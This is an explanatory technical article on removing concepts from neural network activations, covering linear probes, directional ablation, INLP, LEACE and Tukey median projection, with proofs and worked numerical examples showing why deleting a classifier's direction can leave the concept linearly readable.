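# Why removing a linear classifier's direction can leave a concept readable, and how the leftover information is measured

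## What does it mean to remove a concept from a model's activations?

Concept erasure alters the numbers inside a neural network so that a chosen property of the input, such as the gender of a person in a text, no longer shows in them. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) starts with a set of vectors, each labeled with a property, and defines the task as finding a function whose outputs do not predict the property but otherwise keep as much of the original vectors as possible. The simplest candidate finds one direction associated with the property and deletes it. Whether that works depends largely on what "no longer shows" means.

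### Activations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation, written x. Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has 12 layers, each of which computes 768 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). Each of its activations is therefore a point in a space with 768 axes, or an arrow from the origin to that point. We can measure the arrow's length and its angle to other arrows, and project it onto them.

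The property of interest is the concept label, written Z. It comes from outside the model. A researcher collects texts, marks each one as positive (Z = 1) or negative (Z = 0), say, and records the activation that the model computes for each. A linear probe is a classifier trained on those pairs. It multiplies every coordinate of x by a weight, adds the products and an offset b, and predicts Z = 1 if the total

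w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

comes out positive. The list of weights w has as many entries as x, so it is an arrow in the same space. This arrow is the classifier direction. Moving an activation along it changes the probe's score as fast as possible, and moving at right angles to it changes the score not at all.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to the layers of image networks and compared probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains.

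One of their experiments shows that a probe's accuracy depends on the form information takes, not only on whether it is present. On images of handwritten digits, a linear probe applied near the input of a network misclassified 8% of test images. A few layers later the error was 2%, even though the network was untrained and its weights were still random. A layer computes its output from its input alone, so it cannot add information about the digit. The random layers rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. Researchers call a concept "linearly readable" when it is available in that form, which is a narrower claim than saying the information is there.

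### How a probe gets its weights

Most linear probes use logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

and charges a loss for each training example: −log p if the true label is 1, and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. An undecided prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69, a prediction that gives the right label 99% costs 0.01, and one that gives the right label only 1% costs 4.6. Training adjusts w and b until the average loss (the cross-entropy) is as low as possible. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

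The other common choice is the linear support vector machine, or SVM. It does without probabilities. With the labels recoded as y = +1 and y = −1, each example costs

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

the hinge loss. This is exactly zero once the example lies on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size. A further penalty on the length of w keeps the weights small. Since the strip between the scores −1 and +1 has width 2/‖w‖, small weights mean a wide strip, and so the SVM prefers the boundary with the most room on either side of it.

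Both procedures evaluate w by its predictions on the training examples, without measuring how much else in the activation varies with Z.

### Deleting a direction

Directional ablation removes from every activation the part that lies along one direction. First rescale w to length 1, by dividing it by its own length. Then

x′ = x − (x·w)w.

The number x·w measures how far x extends along w, and the formula subtracts that multiple of w from x. If w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the activation is x = (2, 1), then x·w = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2w = (1.2, 1.6) leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along w because x′·w = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

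In two dimensions, this flattens the plane onto the line through the origin perpendicular to w. In 768 dimensions, it leaves a 767-dimensional subspace. Moving x to x′ is the smallest change that removes x's component along w.

After ablation, the probe that supplied w gives every activation the same score, b. It therefore gives the same answer for every input, and its accuracy equals the share of examples for which that answer is correct. This follows from algebra and would hold for any w, even one drawn at random, so it is not evidence that the deletion removed any information about the concept.

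Researchers can apply the subtraction to stored activations and study the result. They can also apply it while the model is running, so that all later layers compute from x′ instead of x, and see what the model does. Directional ablation is the simplest example of an eraser, which is any fitted transformation of activations meant to remove a concept.

### From word vectors to language models

People remove concepts for two main reasons. The first is to limit bias. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives hiring and loan approval as examples of decisions that should not depend on race, gender or age. If the inputs contain no information about these attributes, the decision cannot depend on them. The second reason is to learn whether a model uses a concept. A successful probe shows only that the concept is readable, which Belinkov considers a main limitation of probing. Removing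 the concept and checking whether the model's behaviour changes seems to be a way to find out.

The first motive for removing a concept was to reduce bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Their embedding had 300 dimensions and came from Google News text. Arithmetic on the vectors could complete analogies, but some of the results reflected gender stereotypes. For example, it completed "he is to doctor as she is to …" with "nurse". The practical worry was that this bias could affect search rankings. If "computer programmer" lies nearer to "John" than to "Mary", a search engine built on the vectors may rank John's web page above Mary's even when the pages are otherwise identical.

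Their remedy began with ten pairs of words, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son. They took the difference of the vectors in each pair and found the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. This step used no classifier. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the component along this gender direction and rescaled the result to length 1. They then placed the two members of pairs like grandmother–grandfather at equal distances from each neutral word. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies from the original embedding to be stereotyped, compared with 6% afterwards. The doctor analogy now returned "physician", and scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Schmidt with an independent and simpler version from 2015, which deleted several gender dimensions,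 one for each word pair.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether a new classifier could recover gender bias from the cleaned vectors. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, trained an SVM on 1,000 of them, and used it to predict the bias of the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 98.3% for the same procedure on the original vectors. "Nurse", for example, was no longer biased toward "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and these neighbours revealed its original bias. The SVM used an RBF kernel, which allows curved boundaries, so we can't tell from this result alone what a linear probe would have found. The result does show that measuring bias along the deleted direction reveals little about how much bias remains.

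Ravfogel and colleagues responded in 2020 by taking the direction from a trained classifier instead of from hand-picked word pairs. They reported that one deletion is usually not enough, because a new linear classifier can often still recover the property from what remains. Their method, INLP, therefore repeats the training and deletion.

By 2023 researchers were using the same subtraction to study language models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models by five methods, including logistic regression and the mean difference (the average activation for positive words minus the average for negative ones). In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the directions from these two methods had a cosine similarity of 0.991, where 1 means the same direction. The two methods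 need not agree this closely for other layers or words. When the researchers ablated the sentiment direction in a model that was classifying film reviews, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 221 events, each written in a positive and a negative version with the same tone and audience. The study averaged the differences between the paired activations in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models to get a shared direction. Removing this direction left between 83% and 91% of the length of a typical pair's difference, but that length doesn't measure whether sentiment can still be predicted. Because the direction is the average difference, the leftover differences sum to zero on the texts used to compute it. They may vary from pair to pair with tone or audience and still offer no consistent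 way to tell positive from negative.

### Three tests of removal

Claims that a concept "has been removed" can rest on any of three tests, and the tests can disagree.

The easiest test is to apply the old probe, whose direction was deleted, to the ablated activations. As shown above, that probe cannot detect the concept after the deletion.

A more demanding test trains a new probe, called a refitted probe, on the ablated activations with the same labels and procedure, then scores it on held-out examples. Training can give this probe any weights, so its failure would be evidence that the concept is no longer linearly readable. If it succeeds, the concept is still linearly readable, and the deletion has removed only one of the directions that a probe could use to read it.

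*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both equal to the label y, so that x = (y, y), and the trained probe uses only the first. Then w = (1, 0), and ablation yields x′ = (0, y). The original probe now outputs zero for every input, but a refitted probe can recover y from the second coordinate with no loss of accuracy. Real activations are rarely this simple, but in the small sequence models that Jiang studied, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy after ablation in every case checked.

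The remaining test measures whether the model's behaviour changes, without using a probe. The 76% loss that Tigges and colleagues measured is one such result. Behaviour and readability are separate even in Jiang's toy case. Ablation ruins the model's answers if later layers take y from the first coordinate, but doesn't change them if later layers take y from the second. The refitted probe does equally well in both cases.

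Experiments have found that what a probe can read and what the model does can each change without much change in the other. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a probe for memorized text in Pythia-70M. Projecting out the probe's direction at one layer cut its signal there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the text, with the average probability of each token down by at most about 11%. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found something similar with a more thorough removal. A linear probe detected the beginnings of phrases in the language model BERT with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They deleted directions until linear classifiers did hardly better than that guess, and BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94%.

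*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports the reverse pattern in image classifiers that researchers had altered to forget one class of picture. After four of the forgetting methods, the networks' own outputs identified the forgotten class essentially 0% of the time, while a new linear probe on their internal features identified it 70% to 83% of the time. Not all of that accuracy is left over from earlier training, since the same probe scored 45% on a network retrained as a baseline for true forgetting, but the altered networks still scored 25 to 38 points higher. These methods change the network's weights, whereas directional ablation changes its activations, but with either approach a model can stop acting on a concept that remains easy to read inside it.

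A report that "the probe drops to chance after ablation" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the probe was refitted after the ablation. The original probe is guaranteed to drop to chance, because without its direction it gives every input the same score. A refitted probe may or may not drop, and often it barely does. Deleting a direction that predicts a concept almost perfectly can therefore leave the concept almost as predictable as before.

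## When is no linear information about a concept left?

A refitted probe can fail because the activations contain no linear information about the concept, or because the probe had too few examples or a badly chosen training setting. Ruling out every linear predictor therefore takes a proof. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction if, and only if, the average activation is the same in both classes. However, a predictor can have a poor loss and still be right most of the time.

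### The loss to beat

A predictor that ignores the activation and gives every example the same score can still reflect how common the concept is. Under the cross-entropy loss, the best such predictor assigns every example the probability p, where p is the share of examples with Z = 1. Its average loss is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is the entropy of the labels. With balanced classes this comes to 0.69. If 90% of the examples are positive it comes to 0.33, so a probe with a loss of 0.33 on such data has gained nothing from the activations, even if it is right 90% of the time.

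Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, measure what is left as the gap between this entropy and the lowest cross-entropy that any logistic regression model can reach. They call a representation guarded when the gap is smaller than some chosen ε. Belrose and colleagues allow no gap. They call activations linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor w·x + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Cross-entropy, hinge loss and squared error are convex, but the error rate is not, because its graph is a step.

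### Why equal averages are enough

Write m₁ for the average activation when Z = 1 and m₀ for the average when Z = 0, so that δ = m₁ − m₀. The theorem states that the activations are linearly guarded if and only if δ = 0. Zero covariance between activations and labels is the same condition in another form. For each coordinate i,

Cov(xᵢ, Z) = p(1 − p)δᵢ,

and p(1 − p) is positive as long as both classes occur, so the covariances all vanish exactly when δ does.

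To prove that equal averages are enough, suppose m₁ = m₀ = m and take any linear predictor with score s = w·x + b. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the average score is c = w·m + b in both classes.

The next step uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. For a positive example, logistic regression charges 0.13 for a score of +2 and 2.13 for a score of −2, which averages 1.13. Two scores of 0 have the same average as +2 and −2 but cost only 0.69 each. So when scores spread out around a fixed average, the loss can only rise or stay the same. If L(s, z) is the loss for score s when the label is z, the average loss is at least L(c, 1) among positive examples and at least L(c, 0) among negative ones. Weighting the classes by their shares gives

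expected loss ≥ p·L(c, 1) + (1 − p)·L(c, 0).

The right-hand side is the expected loss of a predictor that gives every example the same score, c. This loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant predictor, and neither can the loss of the predictor we started with.

Nothing in this argument depends on the shape of the two classes. They need not be bell-shaped or equally spread out.

### Why unequal averages always leave an advantage

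For the converse, it is enough to find one convex loss under which a difference between the averages helps, and cross-entropy is such a loss. Start from the best constant, which predicts p for every example, and add a small multiple t of w·x to the score. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label, which at the start is p − Z. Multiplying this by w·x and averaging shows that the expected loss begins to change at the rate

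−p(1 − p)(w·δ)

per unit of t. For w = δ the rate is −p(1 − p)‖δ‖², which is negative unless δ = 0. A small enough step toward δ therefore brings the loss below that of the best constant.

By the same formula, any weight vector w at an acute angle to δ beats a constant predictor once it is suitably scaled. EleutherAI, the research organisation behind LEACE, proved in a blog post that a w at a right or obtuse angle never does. A random w is almost never exactly perpendicular to δ, so either w or −w can beat a constant, though usually by a tiny amount. Linear guardedness is demanding because it rules out even these small advantages.

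This half of the theorem does depend on the loss. Suppose 90% of examples are positive, half of them at +1 and half at −1, and every negative example is at −0.5. The class averages are 0 and −0.5, and logistic regression can use the difference to reduce its loss. Under the hinge loss, the best constant score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.2, and no choice of w and b does better. So if an SVM learns nothing from unbalanced classes, the averages may still differ. EleutherAI states the result about acute angles for the hinge loss too, but the proof takes derivatives, and the hinge loss isn't differentiable at the best constant score.

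### Which single direction works

Directional ablation is linear, so deleting a unit vector u changes the class averages in the same way as the activations. The new mean difference is

δ′ = δ − (δ·u)u.

This is zero only if δ is a multiple of u, so deleting one direction u by orthogonal projection achieves linear guardedness only under that condition. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) introduced deleting the δ direction as mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*.

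Removing a direction u that is close to the mean difference δ can still leave much of δ. If θ is the angle between them, the length of δ′ is sin θ times the length of δ. A cosine similarity of 0.9 leaves 44% of the mean difference. Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.991 between logistic regression and the mean difference in the smallest GPT-2, which would still leave 13%.

The length of the remainder is a poor guide to how readable it is. Suppose δ = (1, 0.1), and within each class the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01. Deleting the first coordinate removes nearly all of δ's length, but the class means still differ by 0.1 in the second coordinate. That is ten times the standard deviation, so a refitted probe could separate the classes almost perfectly. A trained classifier's direction is often not parallel to δ, because logistic regression tilts its weights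 to avoid interference from other features, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains.

Belrose and colleagues also show that an eraser of the form Px + b, where P is a matrix, achieves linear guardedness if and only if Pδ = 0. For a series of orthogonal deletions such as INLP, this means δ must be a linear combination of the deleted directions. P need not be an orthogonal projection, so LEACE can use a matrix that changes the activations less.

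### Equal averages on which examples?

An eraser that makes the averages equal on the examples used to fit it will usually leave a small difference on new examples, because averages vary from sample to sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when LEACE and a linear probe use the same data, the probe must fail by construction, so its failure is not evidence about new data. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell left open how closely guardedness on a finite dataset carries over to the population it was drawn from.

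Averages can also be equal over a whole population but differ within its subgroups. He et al. studied embeddings of chest X-rays that were meant to show whether a patient had a collapsed lung but not whether the patient had a chest tube. Having a tube was strongly associated with having a collapsed lung. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

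Their proof that an eraser cannot avoid this conflict is short. Suppose the average embedding depends only on the diagnosis: a₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and a₀ for the others, with or without a tube. Let π₁ be the share of tube patients who have a collapsed lung, and π₀ the share among patients without a tube. Then the overall averages for tube and no tube differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(a₁ − a₀).

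This is zero only if the tube and the diagnosis are unrelated, or if the average embedding no longer depends on the diagnosis. When the two are related, an eraser can make the average embeddings with and without a tube equal either overall or within each diagnosis, but it can do both only if it also removes the difference in average embedding between diagnoses.

### High accuracy with no advantage in loss

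Even on the fitting data, a linear rule can classify most examples correctly when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose the classes are the same size and each activation has a single coordinate. In class A, 90% of the examples are at +1 and 10% are at −9. All of class B is at 0. The average of class A is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, which equals the average of class B, so the best logistic predictor gives every example a probability of 0.5. Yet a threshold at 0.5 on the coordinate classifies all of class B and 90% of class A correctly, for an overall accuracy of 95%.

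The outliers keep logistic regression from learning this rule. The score x − 0.5 is positive for the ordinary examples of class A and negative for class B, and each of these examples has a loss of 0.47. Each outlier has a loss of 9.5 because its score is far on the wrong side of zero. The average loss is 0.93, compared with 0.693 for the constant. Smaller weights reduce the loss on the outliers but increase it on the other examples. The score 0.1x has an average loss of 0.699, which is still slightly worse than the constant.

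The step in the proof that used Jensen's inequality fails for accuracy, because every error counts the same, however far the score is from the threshold. The average of x − 0.5 in class A is −0.5. Replacing every score in that class with this average raises its error rate from 10% to 100%, whereas a convex loss could not have risen. Accuracy can also exceed 95%. If 1% of class A is at −99 and the rest at +1, the class averages are again equal, and the same threshold is right 99.5% of the time.

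AUROC, a common alternative to accuracy, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. With class A as positive, the score x in the first example has an AUROC of 0.9, because nine in ten members of class A lie above every member of class B. He and colleagues warn that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the class averages are equal. They add that in that case a probe fitted to the optimum under a strictly convex loss, such as the logistic loss, gives every example in its training data the same score, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. A probe trained this way on the first example would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5, even though the score x has one of 0.9.

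The word "strictly" excludes the hinge loss, whose graph consists of straight pieces. In the same example, the score 0.1x − 0.05 has an expected hinge loss of 1, the same as the best constant, and it classifies 95% of cases correctly. An SVM returns the constant only because its objective penalizes large weights.

*Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves a more general result for predictors of the form w·x, with no offset. Given any direction and a standard convex classification loss, there are data for which the sign of the score along that direction gives the most accurate classifier possible, while the weights that minimise the loss are almost perpendicular to it and less accurate. The result does not show that language models produce such data.

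### Medians instead of averages

Haghighatkhah and colleagues count mistakes instead of loss, and consider a removal successful if no linear classifier does significantly better than always naming the larger class. Mean projection can fail this test, which they illustrate with data where a few outliers pull one class's average away from most of its examples. For instance, suppose class A has 90 examples at (5, 1) and 10 at (5, −9), and class B has 100 examples at (0, 0). The averages are (5, 0) and (0, 0), so mean projection deletes the first coordinate. The second coordinate has the same values as the earlier example, and a linear classifier can still reach 95% accuracy.

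Their alternative uses the Tukey median, a centre point that outliers hardly move. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of examples that can lie on one side of a flat boundary through it, counting any on the boundary itself. A Tukey median is a point with the greatest depth, and Tukey median projection deletes the direction that joins the medians of the two classes. Here the medians are (5, 1) and (0, 0). After the deletion, the 90 ordinary examples of class A coincide with all of class B. A linear classifier can still pick out the 10 outliers, but it must get at least 90 of the 200 examples wrong, so its accuracy is at most 55%.

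The class averages now differ because the outliers moved only class A's average. Logistic regression can therefore beat a constant predictor, with a loss that approaches 0.66 compared with the constant's 0.69. On these data, mean projection achieves linear guardedness but leaves accuracy high, while Tukey median projection brings accuracy near chance without achieving linear guardedness.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that after their projection every linear classifier makes at least as many mistakes as the smaller of the two class medians' depths. The projection moves both medians to the same point. If we slide any linear classifier's boundary, without turning it, until it passes through that point, then by the definition of depth the wrong side holds at least as many examples of each class as the depth of that class's median. Sliding the boundary back can correct mistakes in only one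 class, so those in the other remain. In the example the depths are 90 and 100, which gives the 90 mistakes.

The guarantee is weak for arbitrary data. In d dimensions, a class of m examples always has a point of depth at least m/(d + 1), rounded up. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also construct data for which no single deletion can force more than m/d mistakes, rounded up, where m is the size of the smaller class. With 1,000 examples per class and 768 dimensions, both bounds are 2. Tukey median projection is therefore close to the best possible single deletion in the worst case, but a linear classifier can still be 99.9% accurate afterwards.

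Computing a Tukey median exactly also takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions, and a fast approximation may have a much smaller depth. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore used only mean projection in their experiments. They recommend it in practice because most points usually lie close to their class average.

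## Why does a good classifier's direction leave information behind?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its predictions are good, but many different weights give good predictions. Only deleting a direction parallel to the mean difference δ removes all linear information, and nothing in training steers the weights toward that direction. Ravfogel, the first author of both INLP and R-LACE (a later method that trains a projection against a classifier trying to recover the concept), wrote in an online comment that the R-LACE paper began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, but INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification. He added that INLP needs many deletions even on its own training data, so the leftover information is not just due to a failure to generalise to new examples.

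The same comment describes the reverse of ablation, which keeps only the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction w and removes the rest. The probe stays exactly as accurate, because its score depends only on the part that was kept. But the other directions may be unnecessary only while w is available, and a new probe can use them once w is deleted. The unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't show that w holds all the useful information, or that deleting it would leave none.

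### Many directions classify and one erases

EleutherAI calls a linear predictor admissible if its expected loss is lower than that of the best constant predictor. This requires w·δ > 0, as noted in the previous section. Under cross-entropy, any such w becomes admissible with a suitable scale and offset. The requirement holds for any convex loss that never increases as a score moves toward the correct side, such as cross-entropy or hinge loss.

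The proof starts from the earlier result that, by Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with its class average cannot raise the expected loss. If w·δ is zero or negative, positive examples score no higher on average than negative ones, so replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise the loss either. Every example then has the same score, so the original predictor did no better than a constant.

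It therefore takes very little to beat a constant. The directions with w·δ > 0 fill half of the activation space, while the directions whose deletion erases the concept form a single line. For any deletion off that line, we can write down a predictor that survives it. Let u be a unit vector that is not parallel to δ, and take as weights what remains of the mean difference after deleting u:

v = δ − (δ·u)u.

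Since v is perpendicular to u, deleting u doesn't change the score v·x. Because v·δ = ‖v‖² is positive, a suitably scaled v can predict better than a constant. This holds even if u was an excellent classifier.

Deleting δ leaves no admissible predictor intact, because every one has a component along δ. EleutherAI uses this fact to recommend δ for edits that add a vector to the activations. Adding a positive multiple of δ raises the score of every admissible predictor, so we don't need to know which of them the model uses to read the concept. Adding a vector that isn't parallel to δ lowers the score of at least one admissible predictor.

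Beating a constant can mean beating it by very little, so one might hope that a highly accurate probe has to lie close to δ. It doesn't. Suppose each class is a round, bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two centres are 10 apart. A probe at an angle θ to δ sees the centres 10 cos θ apart. With equal classes and a threshold halfway between them, its accuracy is

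Φ(5 cos θ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations above its mean. At 60° this is Φ(2.5), or 99.4%. Deleting that direction leaves the centres 8.7 apart, and a refitted probe makes fewer than one mistake in 100,000. It is more accurate than the probe whose direction we deleted.

Training to the lowest possible loss would find δ in this case, because the clouds are round. But we can't conclude from a good score alone that training has found δ.

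### An SVM depends on the examples near the boundary

When many boundaries separate the classes, an SVM picks the one with the widest strip around it. Haghighatkhah and colleagues argue that this rule is a poor way to choose a direction to delete because it ignores most of the data. If the classes are separable, the direction depends only on points on their convex hulls. (The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins.) Moving the other points around inside the hulls wouldn't change the direction.

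This happens because an example well on the correct side of the boundary has zero hinge loss. Moving it a little keeps its loss at zero, so the best weights don't change. The mean difference δ, by contrast, gives every example in a class the same weight, so moving any one of them changes δ.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pairs of classes that have the same convex hulls but different interiors. To make this concrete, suppose each class has 100 examples. Class A has four examples at the corners of a rectangle, (1, −3), (1, 3), (3, −3) and (3, 3), and class B has four at the mirror-image points, (−1, −3), (−1, 3), (−3, −3) and (−3, 3). The other 96 examples of each class lie inside its rectangle. An SVM that permits no errors puts its boundary halfway between the rectangles, so w = (1, 0) wherever the interior examples are.

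If the interior examples are spread evenly, deleting the first coordinate leaves both classes ranging over the same values, from −3 to 3, and a new classifier does little better than guessing. But suppose class A's interior examples are all in the upper half of its rectangle and class B's are all in the lower half of its own. The SVM returns the same w. After the deletion, a threshold at zero on the second coordinate correctly classifies all 96 interior examples and two of the four corners in each class, so a refitted probe can reach 98%.

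Haghighatkhah and colleagues cite their earlier proof that, if the classes are linearly separable, no linear classifier can separate them perfectly after w is deleted. This guarantees at least one error, but in a dataset of thousands, a classifier that makes only one is still almost perfectly accurate.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* made a similar point about language models. When one boundary separates the classes almost perfectly, many others usually do too, and which one a classifier learns depends mostly on the borderline cases. The learned direction may therefore reflect a handful of ambiguous sentences more than the typical difference between the classes.

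Logistic regression never ignores an example entirely, but examples it already classifies correctly and with confidence have little influence on it. For a positive example with a prediction of 0.99, the slope of the cross-entropy is 0.01 in size, a fiftieth of the slope at a prediction of 0.5. Marks and Tegmark cite a proof by Soudry and colleagues that, on separable data, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression grow without limit while their direction approaches that of the widest strip, which is the direction the SVM finds. Separable data are common when there are hundreds of coordinates and a modest number of examples, so the SVM argument often applies to logistic regression as well.

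### Logistic regression gives noisy coordinates less weight

The direction can also miss δ when the classes overlap and every example counts. Suppose the activations in each class follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, with averages m₁ and m₀ and the same within-class covariance Σ. The density of a class with average m at the point x is proportional to

exp(−½ (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)).

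By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that x belongs to the positive class are the log of the ratio of the two densities, plus a constant for how common the classes are. Both densities contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, so it cancels, and what remains is linear in x:

log [P(Z = 1 | x) / P(Z = 0 | x)] = (Σ⁻¹δ)·x + constant.

A logistic probe's score is its estimate of these log-odds, and the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the estimate is correct. With unlimited data, then, the probe's weights are

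w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Marks and Tegmark prove in a different way that the direction is the same. They rescale the activations so that each class varies equally in every direction, which makes the difference between the class means the best direction, and then undo the rescaling.

If the coordinates vary independently within each class, the formula becomes wᵢ = δᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. Doubling σᵢ cuts the coordinate's weight to a quarter. This makes sense for prediction, since a noisy coordinate is less reliable, but it is a problem for deletion. The difference δᵢ doesn't change, and deleting w removes little of it because the coordinate's weight is small.

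Correlated noise can tilt the probe further, and even give weight to a coordinate that says nothing about the concept. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. To put numbers on this, let y be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let the activation be

x = (y + f, f),

where f is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and is independent of y. Truth changes only the first coordinate, so δ points along (1, 0). But x₁ − x₂ = y exactly, and a well-trained probe subtracts the second coordinate to cancel f. Its direction is (1, −1), 45° away from δ, and it makes no mistakes.

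Deleting this direction replaces both coordinates with their average, y/2 + f. This average is centred on +0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, so a refitted probe is right 84% of the time when the classes are the same size. Deleting (1, 0) instead leaves only f, which contains no information about truth. The perfect classifier's direction is the worse one to delete because it includes the second coordinate only to cancel f from the first.

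Under the Gaussian assumptions, logistic regression returns the right direction, with w parallel to δ, only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying δ by Σ changes its length but not its direction. This requires that, within each class, variation along δ be uncorrelated with variation along every direction perpendicular to δ. Round clouds satisfy this condition, and so do elongated clouds if δ lies along one of their axes. There is no general reason to expect a neural network's activations to satisfy it.

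### The same gap in linear regression

Linear regression has the same gap without any assumption about bell curves. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed it in their 2022 paper. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a column y, with the averages subtracted from both. The weights with the lowest squared error are

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The single direction to delete, they prove, is

Xᵀy.

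After that deletion, the lowest possible squared error equals the variance of the labels, the same error as the best constant prediction. The two expressions differ by the factor (XᵀX)⁻¹, which generally changes the direction. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore conclude that INLP, which deletes the first vector and then repeats the process, may remove more dimensions than it needs to.

Both vectors are familiar. For a binary label, Xᵀy is the covariance between activations and labels multiplied by the number of examples, so it is parallel to δ. The regression weights turn out to be parallel to Σ⁻¹δ. To see this, note that the overall covariance of the activations is the within-class part plus a part due to the difference between the classes:

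S = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

Multiplying S by Σ⁻¹δ gives a positive multiple of δ. Multiplying both sides by S⁻¹ shows that the regression direction, S⁻¹δ, is parallel to Σ⁻¹δ. This holds for classes of any shape, as long as Σ is invertible.

Some training objectives do yield the direction δ. For example, the unit vector w whose score has the largest covariance with the label points along δ, because that covariance is p(1 − p)(w·δ). Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP is optimal for a family of objectives that includes this one. The covariance increases with the difference between the classes' average scores and isn't reduced by noise in the score, whereas noise causes a classifier to make mistakes.

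Logistic regression starts out in the right direction, δ. If training begins with all weights at zero and the offset at the best constant, the first step of gradient descent is exactly along δ, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ there. For the same reason, a very strong penalty on the size of the weights keeps the final w close to δ in direction. The rest of training turns w away from δ as the probe gets better at classifying.

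### A worked example in two dimensions

Take two Gaussian classes of equal size with

δ = (2, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25).

The first coordinate has the larger difference between the classes, but its standard deviation is 2. The second has half the difference and a standard deviation of only 0.5. The logistic regression weights are

w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4),

which is parallel to (1, 8). The probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate.

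To find its accuracy, we need the distance between the two class averages of the score, measured in standard deviations of the score. For the best probe, the square of this distance is

D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 5.

With equal classes the threshold lies halfway between the averages, so the accuracy is Φ(D/2) = Φ(1.118), or 86.8%.

Deleting w projects the plane onto the line perpendicular to (1, 8), which runs along (8, −1). The class averages are 1.86 apart on this line, compared with 2.24 in the original plane, so 83% of the length of δ remains. The standard deviation along the line is 1.99. Dividing 1.86 by 1.99 gives a separation of 0.94, and a refitted probe has an accuracy of Φ(0.47), or 68.0%. Deleting δ instead would bring both averages to the same point and reduce the probe's accuracy to 50%.

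The table compares these two deletions with deletion of the first coordinate. Before any deletion, the best probe is right 86.8% of the time.

| Deleted direction | Its own accuracy as a probe | Length of δ left | Accuracy of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, along (1, 8) | 86.8% | 83% | 68.0% |
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 69.1% | 45% | 84.1% |
| δ, along (2, 1) | 73.2% | 0% | 50.0% |

The direction that erases the concept completely is a mediocre classifier, 14 points behind the best one. Deleting the first coordinate removes more of δ's length than deleting w does, but a refitted probe performs better afterward because the rest of δ lies in the low-noise second coordinate.

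### How much separation a deletion leaves

These numbers come from a general formula. A refitted probe with weights v gives the ablated activation x′ the score v·x′. This equals v′·x, where x is the original activation and v′ is v without its component along w. Refitting after the deletion is therefore the same as finding the best weights on the original activations among those perpendicular to w.

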